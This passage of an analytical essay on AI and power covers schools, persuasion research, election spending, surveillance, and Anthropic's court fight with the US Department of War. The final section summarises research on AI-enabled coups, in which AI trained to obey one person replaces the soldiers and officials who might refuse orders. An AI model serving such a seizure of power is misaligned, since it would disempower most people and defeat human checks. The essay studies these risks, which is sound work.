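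In the address, Leo also comes closer to Rowlands's broader use of "culture of power", which isn't limited to war. Leo used the phrase just after criticising algorithms that decide who is seen, platforms that shape public debate without accountability, and the treatment of workers. Otherwise the speech contained little new. In Gioino's *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (2026), Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about the Pope, described it as a restatement of the encyclical.

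### When the family is the danger

Leo told the legislators that people first learn trust and generosity in the family. Many do, but a parent or spouse can also dominate the rest of the family. A child can't move out, and a wife with no income may not be able to either. A girl whose stepfather hits her might ask a chatbot whether that is normal, and a good answer could direct her to a teacher or the police.

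Outside advice of this kind can give a dependent person more power. But a company that earns money from subscriptions or attention benefits when that person keeps coming back, whereas a helpline succeeds when the caller no longer needs it. Adam's Law addresses part of this conflict by requiring measures against chatbots that discourage a child from confiding in a professional or an "appropriate adult", who need not be a parent. It also requires companies to let parents cut off access for children under 16, which would protect some children but isolate others.

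People also disagree about what counts as a family. Leo follows Catholic teaching, which bases the family on marriage between a man and a woman, while many children grow up with a single parent, two mothers or their grandparents. The definition affects policy, since a measure that favours married couples may do nothing for a single father with unpredictable shifts. It matters less for the argument about influence, because a company gains much the same influence whether its product replaces a mother's advice or a grandmother's.

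There is still little evidence that AI has changed families in lasting ways. Leo's address does not link technology to falling marriage and birth rates, although Gioino presents him as doing so. Both rates began falling in many rich countries long before chatbots existed. To find out whether AI companions change how people form families, researchers would have to follow the same children into adulthood, and by then the companies would probably have changed the companions many times.

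## Who gains influence over education when schools adopt AI?

Parents can block a chatbot on the family tablet, but they rarely choose the software their children use in class. A ministry, school district or university office usually chooses it for thousands of students at once, and the company it picks gains some influence over all of them.

### What there is to influence

A company that supplies a chatbot to schools can influence what pupils are told. A ministry that approves a history textbook can too, but anyone can buy the book, read it and object to its contents. A chatbot writes a different answer for each pupil, and its developer can change how it answers in every school overnight. No inspector could read all the answers, so a slant might go unnoticed for years, even by the developer.

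A supplier also gains influence when a school depends on the supplier's tools and the data stored in them. A school with five years of lesson plans and pupil records in one company's system would find it as hard to switch as a bank that has connected a model to its records.

The least visible influence is over whether pupils learn to judge for themselves. A pupil who doesn't understand percentages can't check a lender's claim that a loan is cheap, so she has to trust somebody. Whoever she trusts gains power over her, and may have nothing to do with the AI company. A school could avoid depending on a supplier by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but its pupils might still copy every answer.

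### Estonia's national programme

Estonia's AI Leap gives upper-secondary students AI tools and trains their teachers. *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, from the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, set out a plan to start with 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers in September 2025 and add 38,000 students a year later. The state pays half the cost and private partners pay the rest, according to Euronews (2026). The only available budget figures, in *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout*, are €3.2 million at first and €6 million in 2026. If these are right, the first phase cost about €160 per student.

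Estonia's government chose the models but had few options. A ministry official told The Innovator that Estonia had looked for European models and found none available. It negotiated with the French developer Mistral, whose product wasn't ready, and signed agreements with OpenAI and Google. The agreements forbid both companies to train their models on student data and require them to store the programme's data in agreed data centres.

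Estonians also have some say in how the tools behave. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the app ask students questions instead of just giving answers, and the Estonian Language Institute helps improve the models' Estonian, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Few schools could obtain such changes on their own. But OpenAI and Google still own the underlying models, and an update could alter the behaviour the researchers worked to produce.

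Estonia has kept its list of suppliers open, so it could bring in another company. Finding one would be harder, because only about a million people speak Estonian and few developers have a commercial reason to serve them well. The schools may not depend heavily on the app yet. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of them used the app each week, according to Apolitical.

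### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, runs the National Academy for AI Instruction with money from three AI companies. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000, according to Fortune (2025). The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, which OpenAI puts at about one in ten in the United States. At about $58 per teacher, this would introduce the companies to many classrooms at low cost.

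The academy's trainers may use any company's tools. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, told Education Week (2026) that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, though she negotiated the partnership and so has some interest in saying this. Even without influencing the curriculum, the companies gain a "wealth of information" on fitting their products to classrooms, according to Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025), and teachers may well keep using the tools they first learned on.

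The union has used the partnership to obtain limits on its funders. Microsoft signed a privacy and safety agreement in September 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, while OpenAI was still negotiating, according to Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* reports that under Microsoft's agreement, every prompt and AI-generated output belongs to the school and its students. Microsoft may not train models on this material, except for narrow safety purposes. But it may "improve products" with records of how people use the tools, once it has removed identifying details, according to Sparks's *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (2026). Sparks points out that AI can often re-identify people in such records by combining small facts about them.

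The agreements make it easier for schools to leave an AI provider. Schools can control new features and export their data, and the version Anthropic signed specifies common formats such as CSV and PDF (Pressian, *美교사연맹과 앤트로픽의 'AI 교섭'이 한국 노동운동에 던지는 질문*). A district can also stop using Microsoft's AI after a serious breach. But when Mother Jones asked what would happen if the company failed to comply, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said remedies depend on each district's contract and "can vary" (*A teachers union and Microsoft just made an AI safety deal*, 2026). Districts also have to opt in for future contracts, and Anthropic's agreement doesn't necessarily cover other companies' products that run on its models.

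A school that can export its files may still have reasons to stay with an AI provider. Anthropic has made Claude for Teachers free until 30 July 2028, according to a report in Malayalam by ETV Bharat (2026). By then, a school's staff may have spent two years building lessons around it without knowing what it will cost to keep using. Google may already be using a similar dependence. Education Week mentions, without giving details, that in November Google demanded that schools accept student use of AI to keep Google Search and its document tools.

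Pressian notes that neither Microsoft nor Anthropic employs the teachers, so neither had a legal duty to bargain with them. The union still had leverage because the companies want teachers to trust and use their products. Josh Golin of the advocacy group Fairplay objects that the Microsoft deal does not address whether pupils should use AI at school at all. Some districts have made that decision themselves. New York City has banned student use of AI for a year in elementary, middle and most high schools, and Los Angeles has restricted generative AI for all its students in 2026–27.

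### A university-wide licence

California State University (CSU) bought ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, for all its students and staff. It awarded the first contract, $17 million for 18 months, without competitive bids, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). In May 2026 CSU renewed for three years at $13 million a year. The licence covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, according to Local News Matters (2026). That works out to about $24 per person a year, compared with $240 for an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that roughly 47% of those people have activated their accounts.

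The central administration of California State University (CSU) chose the supplier. A committee of about two dozen people advised on the wider AI initiative, but only three were faculty members, according to LAist's *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all*. An officer of the student association told the Times of San Diego that she would have expected the administration to meet her organisation first (*Cal State struck a surprise deal with OpenAI*, 2026). In January 2026, faculty members petitioned to cancel the contract, but the administration renewed it. Students and lecturers may decline to use the chatbot, but they can't redirect the money to the courses that CSU is cutting.

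The conversations are stored in a workspace on OpenAI's service, and the contract bars OpenAI from training its models on them. Stan State's *Use of ChatGPT*, one campus's guidance, tells students that the university sees only total usage and that professors can't read their chats, although an official investigation could obtain them. Students lose their accounts when they leave the university. The guidance says they can't export their conversations, but it also gives instructions for doing so.

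CSU's chief information officer, Ed Clark, told LAist that the university kept its first contract short so that it could switch if something better emerged. The renewal is twice as long, but the price fell from about $15 million in the last full year of the old contract to $13 million a year. There is no sign yet that OpenAI has used CSU's dependence to charge more. OpenAI may also value the licence as a way to win future customers, since a graduate who has used ChatGPT for three years has a good reason to pay for it herself.

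### Leo's educational alliance

In section 147 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, after discussing the challenges that AI poses for schools, Leo XIV proposes an educational alliance. Pope Francis had already called for a "broad educational alliance" in 2019, quoting the proverb that it takes a whole village to educate a child. On that view, families, teachers and the community share responsibility for education, and a school that buys AI ought to involve all of them.

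By this standard, the AFT did best at giving teachers a say, and CSU did worst. Parents and pupils have little power in any of the three arrangements. Microsoft's agreement entitles families to a plain-language guide to the tools but gives them no part in decisions about the tools.

But a wider alliance would not settle every dispute. Clark defended the CSU licence by saying that richer campuses were already signing their own deals, which left students elsewhere without access. Buying for everyone fits the principle of solidarity, but subsidiarity favours letting each campus decide. CSU could have served both principles better by paying centrally and letting each campus choose among several suppliers, though it would probably have lost some of its discount.

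### What happens to learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some students practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, whose instructions were designed to protect learning, and a third group had no AI. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

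Most GPT Base users simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost. Both tools used GPT-4, so the difference between them came from how the researchers set them up.

A British trial of guided tutoring had a better result. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 pupils at five secondary schools. Some pupils chatted with human tutors, while others received messages that Google's LearnLM model drafted and human tutors checked. Pupils helped by the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and its authors work for the companies that make the model and the mathematics platform.

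The two trials don't contradict each other. GPT Base let students skip the thinking, whereas LearnLM asked questions that made pupils think, and a person could correct its mistakes before a pupil saw them. The 17% loss is also relative to students who practised without AI, while the British trial's gain is relative to pupils with human tutors.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence, from 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, including practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using them immediately and which would wait a term, then compared exam results with those of earlier years. Students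 took these exams without AI.

Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students, and by 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. The larger figure would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The true effect could be much smaller, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59. Li and colleagues found no clear change in engagement or satisfaction.

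The researchers credit the gains to letting instructors design the tools. That may be right, but the trial randomised when classes got AI, not who designed it, so it can't show whether the same tools would have worked as well if a company had supplied them, or how much of the gains came from instructors rethinking their courses. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the high-school one, so the differing results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

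These findings suggest that a teacher who can change the tool's instructions has considerable influence over whether students learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combines many earlier studies, found no reliable difference in results between AI platforms or model versions. If that is correct, a school that keeps its own lesson designs and prompts need not depend on one supplier, because it could switch without losing much. However, the review may have missed real differences.

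### Does weaker judgement mean weaker resistance?

The larger political worry is that pupils who rely on AI will become adults who can't judge for themselves and so defer more easily to people in power. The trials support only the first step of this argument. A student who copies algebra answers may do worse in algebra, but that doesn't show that she will be worse at judging a minister's speech, or that poor judgment would make her more likely to obey him.

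Some research supports the claim about judgement. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research, acknowledges studies in which general chatbots without teaching safeguards harmed critical thinking. The admission is notable because Microsoft sells AI to schools. However, people who can see through a bad argument may still do nothing about it.

History gives little reason to think that education alone produces resistance. The Nazi student league took control of Germany's national student union in 1931, a year and a half before Hitler became chancellor. In Poland, by contrast, shipyard workers with mostly vocational schooling helped to found Solidarity, the trade union that challenged the communist government. They were organised and brave, and they could stop work. Resistance also takes judgement, because people who can't check an official claim may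 never learn that there is something to resist.

None of these trials measured resistance to power, so the link between classroom AI and political submission is still a hypothesis. Li and colleagues recorded exam scores, engagement and satisfaction, and the two school trials tested mathematics. A direct test, which nobody has yet run, might randomly assign schools to different AI tools and, years later, show the pupils a false official statement and the evidence against it. Researchers could then record who noticed the error and who was willing to complain.

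### Tutoring for those who could never afford it

AI could also weaken the advantage that rich families have long gained by paying for private tutors, who help their children into the best universities and then into powerful jobs. One hour of tutoring a week for 40 weeks costs $2,000 at $50 an hour, while CSU's AI licence costs about $24 per person a year. If AI gives poorer students even part of the same help, it may spread knowledge and influence.

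Some evidence suggests that AI can help students learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho, 2024) describes a test of mathematics hints on 274 people. Those who got ChatGPT's hints learned more than those who got none, and the researchers found no significant difference between ChatGPT's hints and human tutors' hints. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* suggests that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it doesn't do the work for them.

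This is a strong reason not to keep AI out of schools altogether, but access alone won't close the gap. In the 19-university trial, about half the instructors described uneven use, and one said that some students used the AI a lot while the rest used it once. A confident student with a quiet bedroom may gain more from an AI tutor than a student who shares a phone with her brothers. Poorer schools would also be more exposed if the supplier later raised its price or withdrew the service, especially if they had cut their own tutoring staff, whereas rich families could go back to paying a human tutor.

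## How does AI change the balance between citizens, companies and governments?

A company that decides how a chatbot answers pupils can also decide what it tells their parents about a tax or a candidate. In a democracy, citizens, companies and governments all have some power over one another. Governments regulate companies, companies fund politicians and supply government departments, and citizens can vote, sue, protest or switch to another company. AI can change this balance by making persuasion cheaper, creating fortunes that people spend on elections, letting officials watch more people, and making governments depend on a few suppliers.

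### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI could be more persuasive than people who are good at arguing (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize.

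| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won by producing more text. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so anyone who needed a minute to check each one would have fallen behind. Participants were poor at noticing errors, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

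When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. One conversation in spring would probably do little to change an autumn election, but one in the last week of a campaign might do more. The researchers didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

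Politicians need people to act as well as agree. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, though neither effect was detectable a few months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. It also found no correlation between how far AI changed attitudes and how far it changed behaviour, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to how people will vote.

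Whether persuasive AI concentrates power depends partly on who has access to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Ten times as much training compute was associated with only about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. Using personal information about the listener added less than one point, which should ease some fears about messages tailored to each voter. The most persuasive instruction was to supply lots of facts, but it made the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from the later version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

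The same researchers made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a frontier model from August 2024. At each turn, the small model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This suggests that small groups such as charities and extremists could have persuasive AI too, as could foreign governments. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so their system still depended on a large developer.

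If the most persuasive AI model is expensive, rich campaigns gain an advantage over poor ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone can rent it, the advantage goes instead to its developer, who can decide which positions the model will argue for. Two rival candidates might use the same model, and neither could easily tell if it argued slightly worse for one of them.

### Getting voters to listen

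The experiments paid people to have these conversations, whereas a real campaign has to find voters willing to talk to a chatbot about immigration for 14 minutes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates receiving a message from accepting it. In its two experiments, with about 10,400 people, chatbots persuaded about as well as campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter once a campaign had paid to reach people, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. But campaigns could buy far more advertising than conversations, so they didn't think chatbots yet posed a substantially greater threat than ordinary methods.

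Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models shifted attitudes more than campaign advertisements did. A more persuasive chatbot convinces more of its listeners, but doesn't necessarily attract more of them. Suppose a campaign messages a million voters and 1% stay for a full conversation. If the AI wins over one in ten of those, the campaign gains 1,000 votes, which would matter only in a very close race.

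People bring their political questions to popular chatbots, which gives the developers an audience that campaigns have to pay to reach. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed at once only because the remarks were so out of place.

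### Money in the 2026 elections

People who profit from AI can also try to influence politicians directly. In the United States they can donate to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026.

Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by its committee Public First Action, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which takes Public First's spending figure from the group itself.

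| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| The Bores primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because a committee that backed only certain winners would have a perfect record even if it changed no votes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says Leading the Future gave most of its money to candidates who already expected to win.

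The Bores race is more informative, though it is only one race. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June even though his supporters at Public First had spent almost twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. Leading the Future's spending may still have warned other legislators. A state legislator who watched a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising might quietly drop a bill of her own, and that would not show up in election results.

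The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Primaries have fewer voters, who often know little about the candidates, so advertising may have more effect there. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points, industry-linked groups spent over $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, and she lost.

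*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who beat Republican incumbents after campaigning on unease about data centres. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so AI may have had little to do with any one result. But two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than it helped.

The two networks account for only part of the money from people with a stake in AI. Musk, who controls a frontier developer, spent more than $445 million, though he has many other interests in Washington. To measure the effect of this spending, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without it, then follow how the winners voted on AI bills. So far, AI donors have clearly gained access to many future members of Congress, but their money didn't protect their candidates from voters who disliked the industry.

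Public First promotes rules that would restrain AI companies, and many voters want such rules. But one of those companies paid for much of the campaign and could stop paying if the rules became inconvenient, which makes Public First an awkward ally for anyone who wants AI companies to have less power.

### Watching a population

Governments have always been able to spy on citizens, but they used to need a lot of people to open letters and listen to tapes. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989 and well over 100,000 informants, in a country of some 16 million.

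Suppose a country has ten million people who each spend ten minutes a day on the phone. Listening to every call would take about 1.7 million hours a day, or more than 200,000 eight-hour shifts. If software could transcribe and search the calls for ten cents an hour, the same job would cost about $170,000 a day. In this invented example, cheap analysis matters more than cheap microphones because listening takes so much labour. The software would also replace 200,000 people who might have leaked the programme or refused to take part. Losing that check matters even more if a small group is trying to seize power.

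The Chinese region of Xinjiang is the best-documented case. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's phone app in 2019 and found that it marked people as suspicious for things like using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding their front door. According to a leaked official bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the bulletin calls "education and training", and arrested 706.

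Xinjiang also needed tens of thousands of new police to visit people, question them and take them away. The platform directed them where to go, using rules that Human Rights Watch described as fairly simple. With language models, a government could search the content of conversations as well as records, and look for people who complain about officials as easily as for people who use too much electricity.

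Automated analysis can also give officials in a democracy more power over citizens. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare payments with annual tax records. It replaced manual checks and raised the number of people contacted from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. The software spread each person's annual income evenly across the year. A waitress who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six appeared to have earned A$500 a week while on benefits, so the agency told her she owed money. People in her position had to prove the agency wrong, often with payslips they no longer had.

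Robodebt used arithmetic, not AI, but it shifted the balance of power in the way AI could on a larger scale. The agency stopped checking its claims and left that work to the people it accused. It wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. Claimants, journalists and lawyers eventually forced the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful and to repay the money. Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people whom the police platform in Xinjiang mainly targets, had no free press or independent court to turn to. The power officials gain from automated analysis therefore depends a lot on whether citizens can challenge the results.

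### Control through what people see

In section 171 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV describes power that works by making things visible or invisible. This control is less obvious than a government ban on an article, which reveals that the article exists. If a platform shows a post about a strike to almost nobody, the author can still see it on her own page and may conclude that people don't care.

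From section 132 onward, Leo treats truth as a common good and connects it with democracy. The connection doesn't depend on faith. Voters who disagree on how to respond to a hospital's closure can still hold the health minister to account, but not if half of them believe the hospital never closed. The persuasion experiments give this worry some support, since participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. But they don't show that AI makes public debate less truthful overall, because ordinary political advertising is often misleading too.

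Deciding who should protect the truth is difficult. A state that could order platforms to hide falsehoods would control what people see on them, and a ruling party would be tempted to class its critics' claims as false. If companies do the job without supervision, their owners have much the same power. Leo's argument is a good reason to open ranking systems to outside inspection, so that citizens could detect abuse without leaving the judgment to the state or the companies alone.

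### Anthropic and the Department of War

Governments regulate AI companies but also depend on them. The longest public fight over this dependence began with a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

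Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and National Law Review give the main dates:

- In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 27 February, President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.
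- On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use it for the department's work.
- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic in one lawsuit.
- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in another, by two votes to one.

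The government argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Emil Michael, a senior official in the department, welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The department also worried that a commander might find out in the middle of a battle that the software wouldn't help. Anthropic had trained some of its restrictions into Claude, which had already declined tasks from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

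Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views, had misused a security law and had sidestepped the normal way to cancel a contract. Judge Lin largely agreed. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. Judge Lin applied a law on sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and held that a company openly enforcing its contract isn't one. The appeals court applied a law that covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. He also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because,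 in his view, the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

The September ruling allowed the department to keep excluding Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work. Judge Lin's ruling against the government's wider restrictions remained in effect. Anthropic said it might seek further review.

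### A check on government or a company overruling it?

Anthropic's refusal can be seen as a check on the state. If software takes over work that soldiers and analysts once did, they lose the chance to refuse an order, and a restriction in the software restores a little of that check. The phrase "any lawful use" offers less protection than it seems to. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model that could combine such data for millions of people might make mass surveillance possible before any court or legislature had considered it.

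The department's supporters can reply that voters elected the President, but nobody outside Anthropic elected its board. If one company may veto surveillance, another could refuse to help defend an ally whose government the company's owner dislikes. Anthropic also chose its two prohibitions itself and could drop them, so citizens who rely on them are trusting the goodwill of a firm whose founders hold just over half the votes.

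Both arguments are sound because they concern different powers. A government should be free to buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms, and a supplier should be free not to sell. If the department had only ended the contract, neither side would have dominated the other. But the designation also restricted what other companies could use in their defence work, and it made refusal riskier for every future supplier. That is why Henderson's objection seems to me the strongest point in the case, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's terms.

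The dispute also shows roughly how much each side needed the other. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, a sign that it couldn't replace the model immediately. But it still decided to do without Claude, and a company's refusal restrains a government only while no comparable supplier accepts the work. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth in total little more than 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A small firm that depended on defence orders would have found it much harder to refuse.

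### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. As the Associated Press reported in September 2026, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

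The accord might still improve companies' behaviour, since a company that publicly promises an audit would be embarrassed to skip it. But it is an agreement between a president and six companies, with no formal role for Congress or the public. The companies can leave it, and the President can still put pressure on them in other ways, as Anthropic had just found. A safety law would bind future presidents as well as companies, and could let citizens enforce it in court.

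### AI in the hands of citizens

AI can also strengthen citizens, and experiments suggest it helps them deliberate. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, described in Science in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafted a statement that it predicted the group would accept, then revised it in response to their criticism. In tests with more than 5,000 British participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. A council that could once afford only a few such groups could run hundreds, although whoever controlled the model would have some influence over what counted as common ground.

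Talking to AI can also inform people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2026) in which conversations with AI raised political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. They also cite two studies by Costello and colleagues, one in which talking to AI durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories and another in which AI persuaded people to believe them. The effect on citizens depends on the instructions the model receives.

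AI may also make it easier for citizens to organise. A tenants' association with no staff could use a model to summarise a 900-page planning application, translate a leaflet into six languages and answer members' questions at midnight. There is less evidence for this than for deliberation, and citizens may lose the benefit of sending more messages if officials stop reading them. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and a single college student with simple software had produced most of the rest. The software let one student send comments on a similar scale to an industry, but real citizens' comments were lost among the fakes.

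AI can be most useful to people who deal with officials in a language or style that isn't their own. In 2023, villagers near New Delhi began using Jugalbandi, a chatbot that answers questions about government schemes over WhatsApp in several Indian languages. A farmer who can't read an English form can ask aloud whether his father qualifies for a pension and what papers to bring. He no longer has to pay a middleman or trust a clerk who may want a bribe. But he still needs an official to approve the pension. If the office used software to reject applications, he could use AI to write a much better appeal and still never reach a person able to change the decision.

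## Could a small group use AI to take control and keep it?

Officials have stopped or slowed many attempts to seize or abuse power by refusing to carry out orders. The main argument about AI and coups is that a leader with sufficiently capable AI would no longer need the people who might refuse.

### What counts as extreme?

Researchers use the term extreme power concentration for something well beyond ordinary dictatorship. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar is concerned with a small number of people being able to make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs focus on cases where AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", in an order that sustains itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

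| | 80,000 Hours | Stead and Hobbs |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A few people make all the important decisions | Most people are severely disempowered |
| Scope | The future of humanity | A majority of people, with global disempowerment as the extreme risk |
| Duration | Probably very long, but not part of the definition | Irreversible by definition |

A coup in one country would not reach either threshold by itself. Hadshar points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. Suppose a general used AI weapons to take over a country of 50 million people and ruled it for 20 years. This AI-enabled coup would be a disaster for those people, but most of humanity would still be outside his control. If he then ruled the whole world for ten years before a revolt removed him, the case would arguably meet Hadshar's threshold but not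 Stead and Hobbs's.

Irreversibility is a hard test to apply because nobody can observe it at the time. In January 1989 East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, said that the Berlin Wall might still be standing in 100 years, but it fell that November.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could eventually replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers even dictators depend on, and that whoever trained it could make it obey one person. They are describing AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. It would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and control robots that could replace soldiers.

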